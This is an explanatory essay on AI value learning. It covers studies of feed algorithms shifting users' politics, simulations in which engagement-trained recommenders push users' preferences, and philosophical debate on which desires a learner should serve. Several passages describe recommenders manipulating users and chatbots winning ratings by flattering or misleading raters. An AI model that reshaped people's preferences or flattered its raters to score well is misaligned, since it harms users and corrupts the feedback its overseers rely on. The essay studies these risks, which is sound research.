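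Self-reports and behaviour therefore moved in the same direction. A learner that compared people's answers with the accounts they followed could infer conservative preferences from the agreement, even though the feed had contributed to both. Some of the answers concerned current events, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, so people's beliefs about the facts may have changed more than their values.

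Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, and those accounts then supply much of their chronological feed. In support of this, they found that seven weeks on the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by nine percentage points. But the experiment switched the algorithm on for one group and off for a different group. The first group had chosen the chronological feed over the default, and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

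Changing attitudes on purpose can be difficult. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives, most designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of this hostility by only 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

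The extension didn't work on phones, so people still saw many unaltered posts. A change made by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect. Still, neither experiment found an effect close to the one in the 20-round example. Real systems may shift preferences slowly, or only for some people.

None of these studies showed a deployed AI system changing brain, behaviour and self-report measures together. Gauthier and colleagues came closest, finding changes in self-reports and behaviour, but they did not measure brain activity. False price labels changed both people's ratings of wine and their brain responses to it, and cue-approach training changed choices and brain signals, so it would not be surprising if an AI system affected all three measures. But those were laboratory experiments without an AI system acting on its own estimates of what people wanted.

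### When changing people pays

Training an AI system on a measure that improves when people's preferences change may be enough to make it change them, even if it has no plan to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2022 simulations, in which users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

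The researchers represented each preference and each item as a direction. An item scored highest when it pointed the same way as the user's preference. They then scored the chosen items by the users' current preferences, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
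|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement and the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. It was the best of the three recommenders when judged by users' final preferences, but the worst when judged by their initial ones. A learner that checked its recommendations only against current preferences would have found the closest match where users' preferences had changed most.

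Training on all three scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the setting to reward manipulation. The results therefore show how the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences a system should serve if it can change them. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100 by his original preferences and converts him, and each one after that scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

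A system that judges its actions by Bob's final opinion will convert him too, because he ends up approving of everything it did. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. A chatbot can get a high rating by flattering or misleading the rater, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them.

Using Bob's original preferences protects him only if the system measures them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it measures them afterwards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to convert him again if he loses interest by himself. Even reliable knowledge of someone's starting preferences can lead to bad results. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it while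 he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preferences an AI system should serve. Each rule either permitted unwelcome influence in some cases or was so cautious that the system could do very little. Having the system optimize over a shorter period can help, because some kinds of influence take time to work. But clickbait works immediately, so a system that ignores the future may use more of it.

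### Baselines, comparison groups and outside measures

The simplest safeguard is to measure people before they use the system. In the 20-round example, a baseline would show that the man's behavioural measure had risen from 0.5 to 0.76 and his self-report from 0.2 to 0.73. Those increases would be a reason to investigate what had changed. Without the baseline, the learner would detect only that the two measures had moved closer together.

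A baseline measured after people start using an AI system can already include the system's effects. In the experiment on X, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. A researcher who studied only these people and switched some of them to the chronological feed would have found no political effect, and might have concluded that the algorithm had none. Gauthier and colleagues think this could explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from turning off their algorithms.

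A baseline also can't show why someone changed. The man might have become interested in politics because his local hospital closed. A comparison group helps, especially if researchers randomly choose who uses the app. If similar people who don't use the app go from 0.5 to 0.55 over the same period, the app accounts for about 0.21 of the 0.26 rise in the average user's behaviour.

Comparing averages can miss much of a system's influence. A personalised system might make some people more political and others less, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers should therefore also check how strongly people's later scores correlate with their baseline scores. In the personalised example, the correlation fell to 0.14. If it stayed at 0.8 in the comparison group, the system would be changing people even if the two groups had the same average.

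It is also hard to keep a comparison group unexposed. People who don't use the app may have friends who send them its videos. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, but a random feed can influence people too, for example by introducing someone to a hobby they would never have looked for.

Measures that the system can't directly influence help guard against selection and changed answers. Stray and colleagues sent participants surveys outside their feeds, so the ranking algorithms didn't control the questions. A system that learns from conversation could ask people for their own views before showing them a draft or a prediction. Yun and colleagues recommend something similar, and also suggest showing people the evidence both for and against a prediction.

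If an app has changed what a person wants, the new preference will show up in their survey answers, purchases and brain scans. An independent scan would then make the agreement between these measures look stronger without showing where the preference came from. Outside measures are most informative when researchers take them before and after exposure, in people randomly assigned to use the system or not.

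Developers should also avoid rewarding a learner for agreement it can cause. If they reward it when people's later answers match its predictions, it can succeed by predicting better or by making people more predictable. They could instead test its predictions against answers people gave before it could influence them. This removes one incentive to change people, but the learner's recommendations could still change them as a side effect.

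### Teaching and good advice

Teachers, doctors and friends change people's preferences all the time, and people often want them to. An AI tutor that left every student exactly as interested in chemistry as before would be a poor tutor. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about AI systems for education and therapy, where influence may be the main reason to have the system.

The scores alone don't show whether an influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob's example can seem harmless, or even desirable, if the same scores come with a different story. For example, a woman who dislikes opera might come to love it after a friend drags her to one. The first evening would score −100 and the next two +100 each, the same as Bob's conspiracy theories, but few people would say that the friend had wronged her.

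One of the eight rules would allow a system to influence someone only if every version of the person, before and after, considered the influence at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Opera also fails this test if the woman's earlier self would rather have stayed at home. The rule would therefore prevent some changes that people are later grateful for.

Asking for people's consent in advance would help in many cases. Someone who signs up for a chemistry course has agreed to let a teacher try to change how she thinks about chemistry, while Bob never asked anyone to interest him in conspiracy theories. But people can't always foresee which changes they will welcome, and they can agree to influence without understanding how it works. Some philosophers therefore look at how a person came to have a preference when deciding whether it is really theirs.

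But even when influence is good, the agreement it produces isn't evidence that the original estimate was right. A piano teacher might tell a boy's parents that he loves Bach when he actually likes film music. After two years of her lessons, he practises Bach without being told to and says it is his favourite. The lessons may have been very good for him, but she was wrong about what he loved when they began.

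## Why more data cannot settle which motives count

Suppose a value learner had solved every measurement problem described so far and knew exactly what a person would do in any situation. It would still have to work out which of her actions show what she wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of information about behaviour can settle this.

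They describe a person as having two parts. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The observed behaviour, π, is what the planner does with the scores:

π = p(R).

The learner observes only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like having to name two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

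### Three explanations for taking the cake

Suppose a woman takes a slice of cake whenever anyone offers her one. At least three pairs of planner and reward would produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Score for taking cake | Score for refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: picks the higher score | 1 | 0 | Takes the cake |
| Perverse: picks the lower score | −1 | 0 | Takes the cake |
| Reflex: takes cake whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake |

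A person who reaches for cake may want it and be good at getting it. She may want to avoid cake but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and reach for the plate automatically. A learner that accepted the first explanation would buy her cake, one that accepted the second would hide the cake, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she crosses town for a slice, the learner can explain the journey in all three ways. The perverse explanation always fits her behaviour because it reverses both the scores and the way the planner uses them, and the two reversals cancel out. This works for any planner, including one with ordinary human biases.

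Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The woman might care only about collecting stamps but have a planner that turns that goal into eating cake.

A learner that doesn't know what someone wants has no safe choice either. Suppose the learner must either buy her cake or keep cake away from her, and an outcome scores 1 if she wants it and −1 if she wants to avoid it. The wrong choice scores 2 points less than the right one. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average, which is 1 point less than the right choice whatever she wants, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. More generally, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that a learner that knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

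### Choosing the simplest explanation

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule favours the sensible explanation of the cake. They measured the complexity of each explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. All three cake explanations come close to that minimum. The reflex explanation needs only the behaviour and an instruction to ignore the scores. In the competent one, whatever she does scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The perverse one makes those scores negative and has her choose the lowest.

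Her friends would probably give a longer explanation, perhaps that she loves cake at birthdays, takes it at work to be polite, and eats it late at night when tired, then regrets it. A program that encoded this explanation would also have to specify which slices were lapses and how bad each was. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to include its size for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

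The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the reflex explanation is an unproven conjecture, and it could be wrong. The shortest way to generate something as varied as human behaviour might be to simulate a person with wants and flaws. The reflex explanation would then have to contain that simulation, and would be slightly longer than the sensible one.

Reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) include a similar criticism. One reviewer thought the paper assumed without justification that information about biases would add much complexity, but found the reply convincing. The same reviewer thought the result about worst-case losses added little to Everitt's. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people.

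Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest program, its exact opposite is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so Occam's razor would give the learner little reason to prefer one to the other. Which program is shorter can also depend on the programming language.

We could do the same in physics by adding two cancelling minus signs to the law of gravity, and nobody would worry. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that this is because the two versions of the law make identical predictions, so they are interchangeable in practice. An engineer can build the same bridge with either one. The competent and perverse explanations of the cake also make identical predictions, but they lead the learner to do opposite things.

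A commenter on the post *reward learning summary* suggested giving more weight to planners that would do well with many reward functions, because evolution makes them more likely to exist. Suppose the scores for taking and refusing cake are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competent planner then gets 0.67 on average, the reflex 0.50 and the perverse planner 0.33. This is a good reason to doubt that the woman is perverse, but it is less useful for ordinary lapses. A learner that relied on it heavily would tend to mistake a habit or craving for a wish that someone was successfully carrying out.

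### What assuming rationality makes possible

Much recent research on inferring rewards assumes that people are rational apart from random noise. Even under that assumption, behaviour alone does not identify their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly by scoring each action as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the woman takes cake 90% of the time, taking it scores −0.11 and refusing it scores −2.30. The Bradley-Terry model converts that gap into a 90% chance that she takes cake.

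These scores only describe what she does. She might dislike cake and eat it to please an aunt who may leave her a house, but the scores would assign the value to the cake itself. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an estimated reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it or wrongly think it is closed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that without further assumptions, rewards remain ambiguous "regardless of how rich the data is".

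If researchers do assume rationality, the right data can help a lot. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments, where actions have sufficiently different consequences, can reveal all their rewards up to a constant. For instance, the woman might stop eating cake once her aunt has died. Researchers can also predict some reactions to a change without knowing the rewards exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines what AI agents might do when their behaviour doesn't fully reveal how they model the world.

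Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. A perverse woman who wanted cake and wanted to lose the house would eat cake while her aunt was alive and stop afterwards, just as the rational woman would. Researchers can infer what she wants from the second environment only if they already know how competently she pursues it.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes using the connections between a person's values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a learner can infer that she doesn't want flu, and then predict that she would value other ways of avoiding it. Evidence from one part of her life can help interpret another. This improves on treating each choice separately, but it assumes that people mostly choose sensible means to their ends. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help a man smoke if he does so only because he wrongly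 believes it does him little harm.

### What brain scans and questions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which information about how someone decides would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, but through a different calculation.

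A brain scan might also help distinguish a reflex from a deliberate choice. If the scan showed no sign that the woman was comparing cake with the alternatives, and she kept taking it after she was too full to enjoy it, the reflex explanation would become more likely.

But the scan helps only if researchers know what the brain activity means. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that reading Alice's mental "program" works only if a variable that seems to stand for her cards really does. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain explicitly stores a value for each action. Some critics prefer models that adjust behaviour directly, although Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that those models are not really free of values. There is also a philosophical dispute about where to look for values, and *locating values in the space of possibilities*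 argues against identifying them closely with the brain's reward systems.

Self-report is especially useful for finding out what people believe. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the tin contains it. Asking him what is in the tin would probably show which explanation is right. When the goal is obvious, researchers can also infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and used their serves to estimate how likely they thought each type of serve was to succeed.

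Each new channel needs its own account of how values produce the signal, just as behaviour needs a planner:

brain signal = f(values, other causes)

self-report = g(values, other causes).

A strong response to cake could reflect liking, an urge or just attention, and a woman who says cake means little to her may say so only because she is embarrassed. Researchers can test some of these possibilities, but each test relies on further assumptions about f or g.

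When a woman chooses cake, says she wanted it and shows a strong brain response to it, the idea that she wanted to avoid it looks absurd. Yet a smoker who is trying to quit can crave a cigarette and smoke it while wanting to avoid it. Better measurements of his craving and his wish to quit couldn't show which one should guide the learner.

### From facts about motives to what ought to happen

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, associated with the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. Hume argued that a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only describe what is. The two problems are related but distinct.

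If people really have planners and reward functions, there is a fact about which pair each person has. Neuroscience might reveal it even if behaviour doesn't. Suppose it shows that the woman takes six out of ten slices of cake for the taste, three out of politeness and one because of a late-night urge she wishes she didn't have. Even with no uncertainty left about her motives, the learner would have no basis for deciding whether to order cake for her office, because these facts don't determine whether wants that come from politeness or unwelcome urges should count.

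Conversely, everyone might agree that a learner should serve only endorsed values, but not know which of the woman's motives she endorsed. More data would help identify those motives, but it can't settle whether a learner should serve only endorsed values, just as the smokers' correlations couldn't show whether to call their common factor a craving or a value.

Facts still matter a great deal once we accept a normative premise. For example, if the learner shouldn't act on wants that depend on false beliefs, it matters whether the woman thinks the cake is sugar-free.

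### Normative assumptions as labels

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares these assumptions to labelled data. A program can learn to recognise cats from a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones. Similarly, a value learner could combine plenty of unlabelled behaviour with some judgements about what that behaviour means.

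One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that an idealised version of someone's preferences should leave out unconscious prejudices and fears. Researchers could check the factual claim that the shouting person is angry. But the claim that morality matters more than taste is a bridging premise, which people can reject without misreading the data.

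Gorman and Armstrong's own simulation shows how much depends on the labels. In it, a system recommends videos with ten features. Five, such as genre, concern the user's preferences, and five, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrationalities. The probability that the user watches a whole video is

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the user's irrational weaknesses. A system that knew both and tried to maximise viewing got users to finish 77% of its videos. One that chose the videos closest to their preferences managed only 46%. But users gained about 3 points from each of that system's recommendations, on average, and lost about 2.4 from each of the other's.

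Δ_R and Δ_p enter the viewing formula in the same way. If we swapped the labels, so that a love of cliffhangers counted as a preference and a taste in genre as a weakness, the viewing data would look the same. Only the users' gains and losses would change, because Gorman and Armstrong counted only preferences towards them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a learner with only viewing records could not discover which five features to count.

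Labels also depend on who provides them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, watch what the AI does, and revise them, which is risky if the AI becomes powerful before the programmers finish.

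Researchers can also give one measure priority over another. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a Dutch survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. Someone might support a policy associated with sustainability but mention only saving money. In such conflicts, Liscio and colleagues gave priority to the explanation, citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people treat what they value as a reason when they deliberate. This brought their estimates closer to those of human judges. But the method assumed that explanations should outrank choices, and the survey didn't establish this.

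### Temptation as a built-in bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) took a more direct approach and wrote particular biases into the planner. Its model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes people more impatient when a reward is near. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The model divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience.

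In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To see how this could happen, suppose k is 1, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. A doughnut gives her 6 points when she arrives and costs her 4 a step later. The café gives her 1 point on arrival and 4 a step later. From her starting point, the discounted values are

doughnut: 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70

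café: 1/6 + 4/7 = 0.74,

so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 1/3 + 4/4 = 1.33. She goes in.

Evans and colleagues' model can detect this pattern. After three trips on which an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A model that did not account for impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. For anyone trying to eat better, the first result is a clear improvement.

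The model can conclude that Alice "really" prefers the café because it defines preferences as the points before discounting, which in the worked example total 5 for the café and 2 for the doughnut. We could instead define her preferences as the discounted values at the moment of choice. The model would then predict the same route, but the doughnut would win by 4 to 1.33. Evans and colleagues decided in advance to put impatience in the planner, as a bias, rather than in the reward, as part of what she wants.

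They defend the model partly by comparing its explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people judged explanations for routes like Alice's, and those who saw an agent end up at the doughnut shop rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible. They had already seen the agent choose the café on two earlier trips, which encouraged that interpretation, but many of us would explain a friend's behaviour the same way. The agreement is good evidence that the model captures a common way of explaining behaviour, including the assumption that a plan made at home should count for more than an appetite felt outside the shop.

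## Premises from ethics about endorsement, information and history

One possible bridging premise gives a plan made at home priority over an appetite felt outside a shop. Philosophers have defended several others, but most of them were writing about what makes a life go well or an action free, so a theory that works for its original purpose may still make a bad rule for a value learner.

Suppose that brain, behaviour and self-report measures all agree that each of four people strongly wants something. A man in treatment for alcohol dependence craves a drink but wishes the craving did not affect him. A dinner guest wants to buy the €3 wine that her host poured from an €18 bottle. A woman turns on the television every evening out of habit, without noticing that she stopped enjoying it years ago. A man has become interested in politics because a video app kept showing him political videos.

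### Whatever a person actually wants

The simplest premise is this: a value learner should give people what they actually want, with more weight on what they want more strongly.

This premise comes from the desire theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The best argument for the theory is that it ties a person's good to what that person cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good for people and yet fail to engage them in any way. The premise comes closest to directly justifying the inference from agreement between measures to correct values. Whatever drives someone's choices, ratings and brain responses is very probably something they want, and if the premise is true, the inference needs nothing more.

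In 1984 Derek Parfit argued against the theory that satisfying strong desires makes a life go better. He imagined that someone injects you with a drug, and you then wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose. The drug gives you no pleasure, but going without it for more than an hour would be extremely painful. You have ample supplies, so you satisfy the desire at once every day. The theory implies that the injection made your life better, which Parfit found implausible. Warren Quinn similarly imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw, and could not see how this gave him a reason to do it.

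In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) replies that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they want what they find genuinely attractive and tend to view with pleasure. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling wanted the visit more in the behavioural sense, since he chose it, but it didn't appeal to him at all.

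Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. On this view, turning on radios does Quinn no good, and the drug does Parfit's addict no good if it doesn't appeal to him. If it does appeal to him and is harmless, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits, as someone might from being introduced to a new hobby, even if he wishes he weren't addicted.

The woman with the television is much like Quinn's radio case, so under Heathwood's version her habit doesn't count. The drinker is a harder case. Heathwood describes a smoker who is trying to quit as wanting cigarettes "with gusto", so some cravings are genuine attractions. But if Robinson and Berridge are right, a drinker can also feel a strong pull towards alcohol that has little to do with pleasure. Pickard argues in *Craving for drugs* that craving comes in three varieties, and a learner shouldn't assume they all involve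 attraction.

Even a genuine attraction is only one of the desires that affect how well off a person is. *The problem of defective desires* (Heathwood, 2005) argues that desire theories can explain why it is sometimes bad for people to get what they want, for example because satisfying one desire can frustrate others. Suppose that a drink tonight would satisfy a desire of strength 6, but would frustrate the man's desires for a clear head at work (strength 3) and for his daughter's trust (strength 5). On such a theory, the drink leaves him worse off by 2. However well the measures of craving agree, they give only the strength of his desire for the drink.

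The guest's wish for the wine counts even though it depends on a false belief, because Heathwood rejects any requirement that desires be well informed. Heathwood also includes desires that people didn't form autonomously, so the man's new interest in politics counts as much as any of his old ones.

This premise is dangerous in a value learner because, if every new desire that gets satisfied is a gain, the learner has an incentive to create desires that are easy to satisfy. A friend who introduces people to hobbies does this occasionally, but a recommender could do it to millions of users. By this standard, the recommender that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist would have succeeded.

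Heathwood's restriction to genuine attractions also causes a problem for a learner that it doesn't cause for a theory of well-being. If you long for the last slice of pizza but let your friend have it, and never regret this, Heathwood says, plausibly, that you acted against your own interest, because you were attracted to eating it yourself. But people want help with their commitments as well as their pleasures, and a learner that served only genuine attractions would spend the money you had set aside for your friend's birthday on another slice for you.

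To apply Heathwood's version, the learner would have to measure attraction separately from choice, perhaps by asking whether people look forward to something and checking whether they would miss it. Heathwood admits that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but points out that relying on something easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true.

### Wants that a person endorses

An endorsement premise is more selective: a value learner should act on a want only if the person wants that want to move them.

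The idea comes from a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt, which describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but wishes the craving didn't move him to act. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The third, a "wanton", has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. All three could take the same dose, have the same brain response and give the same answer to "How much do you want this?"

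The case of the unwilling addict is the best argument for the premise. He can say that the force making him take the drug is not his own, and a learner that got him the drug would wrongly serve a desire he was already failing to resist.

Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor might want to feel a craving for heroin to understand patients, but not want to take any. Greenspan, a philosopher who used to smoke, recalls objecting to the smoking and its ill effects. Greenspan would have been content to keep the desire if giving up the behaviour alone had been just as easy.

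This is a problem for the question about the pill that removes the wish to smoke. Someone like Greenspan might see no need for the pill, and the learner would wrongly record that they endorse smoking. A better question would be whether people want their wish to smoke to determine what they do.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questioned why a desire about a desire should have any special authority. It is another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". If a third-order desire has to settle which second-order desire wins, we will need a fourth to back up the third. Frankfurt had said that people can end this series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include another problem case, in which a hypnotist implants the second-order desire. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt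 himself later asked what authority higher-order attitudes have.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life.

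People can also value satisfying their appetites. Most people think it is good to enjoy food when they are hungry, and would consider it a loss to live on tasteless capsules. Watson gives two warnings that affect how a learner should collect self-reports. A strong desire can temporarily change what people say is good, so the learner should ask someone about drinking after a craving has passed, and ask more than once. Upbringing can also leave people with attitudes that sound like values. A woman raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving her husband even though she sees no justification for staying. A questionnaire about guiding principles could easily record her guilt as a value.

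David Lewis's view is closer to Frankfurt's. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. But Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, counts a thing as a value only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include being able to imagine it fully. A teenager who wants to want a life of crime, after watching too many films about it, may therefore value something that isn't a value.

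Under the endorsement premise, the drinker's craving doesn't count, because he has rejected it. The learner has to find this out from him, not from his diagnosis. In *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, Savulescu and Foddy maintain that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire.

The guest is probably happy to let a wish for delicious wine guide her, so her wish counts despite the false label. The woman with the television hasn't noticed her habit, so she has taken no position on it. The learner would have to point it out and then ask her whether she endorses it. The man with the app may well endorse his interest in politics. If he does, the interest counts, even if the app also produced the endorsement.

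### Huckleberry Finn

Giving priority to reflection assumes that people's considered judgements are better than their impulses. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy in the slaveholding South, helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is robbing Jim's owner and decides to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says he is white, then blames himself for being weak.

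The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a conscience formed by a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit because she thinks he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is a good reason to help him even though Huck would not describe it as one.

A learner that followed the endorsement premise would help Huck turn Jim in. A defender of the premise could use Watson's point about upbringing to argue that Huck's belief in slavery isn't really one of his values. But Huck later thinks it over alone, writes to Jim's owner, and feels better for doing so. He then tears up the letter and expects to go to hell for it. If his belief doesn't count as a considered judgement, many of ours won't either.

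Most readers probably see Huck's kindness as part of his true self. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, when someone rejects their own desire to do something good, people tend to think the desire belongs to that person's true self. This weakens the argument from the unwilling addict. We may side with him against his craving partly because we think addiction is bad, not only because he rejects the craving.

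The learner could handle Huck's case with a separate rule against harming others, since it shouldn't help return anyone to slavery, however sincerely its user wants to. But consider the young man who blocks a dating app because of his family's disapproval. Under the endorsement premise, the learner should favour the blocking software, and a rule against harming others wouldn't help because he is the person most likely to suffer.

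### What an informed person would want

The young man might change his mind if he knew that his family would come round. This suggests the informed-preference premise that a value learner should act on what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Getting what she wants would do her no good, because of facts she doesn't know.

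Richard Brandt proposed a theory of this kind in 1979, and Railton developed it in 1986. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes Railton's version as concerning what the informed self wants the actual self to desire. We can't simply ask what the informed self would want for itself, because its situation is so different from the actual self's. Someone who knew every street in Lisbon would have no use for a map, but would want a lost visitor to have one.

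The difference also matters for the drinker. He already knows what alcohol is doing to him, and learning more might not weaken his craving. But a fully informed version of him would probably not want him to keep craving alcohol.

De Font-Reaulx asks about a man who smokes only because he believes that it barely affects his health. He buys cigarettes, says that he wants them, and has no objection to wanting them, so under the endorsement premise a learner should help him smoke. Under the informed-preference premise it should not, because he wouldn't smoke if he knew the truth. Endorsement itself often depends on information. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* explains that an alcoholic's desire not to crave a drink comes from knowing the damage that drinking will do. The smoker lacks the knowledge about his health that might make him object to his desire to smoke.

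The sensible first step is to warn him of the risk. If he then quits, that answers the question. If he keeps smoking, the learner will have to find out whether he didn't believe the warning, couldn't stop, or thought the risk worth taking.

Having full information is much harder to make sense of than knowing one fact about cigarettes. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of judging all our possible lives from above. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who had lived in a dozen capital cities could not learn what it is like to spend a whole life in one village without ever wondering about anywhere else.

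In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern describes two ways around this problem that Sobel considers. The informed self could live the lives one after another, but its memories of the earlier ones would alter its experience of the later ones. It could instead forget each life before starting the next, but then its judgements at different times might conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations we would remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

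Gwern replies that an informed self doesn't have to be infallible, and quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory that requires less than full information might escape these objections. That seems the right lesson for a value learner, which needs a guest to know what the wine cost but not to have lived every possible life.

A more modest theory would still have to explain why the informed self's advice should bind the actual person. Rosati objects that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Suppose a shy man admires boldness and wants to become bold. An informed self that starts from his present motives may advise him to stay at home, and he could reasonably reply that he was asking what sort of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that the informed self's starting motives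 can include his ideal of boldness. That helps, but the learner must then decide how much weight to give the ideal against the shyness.

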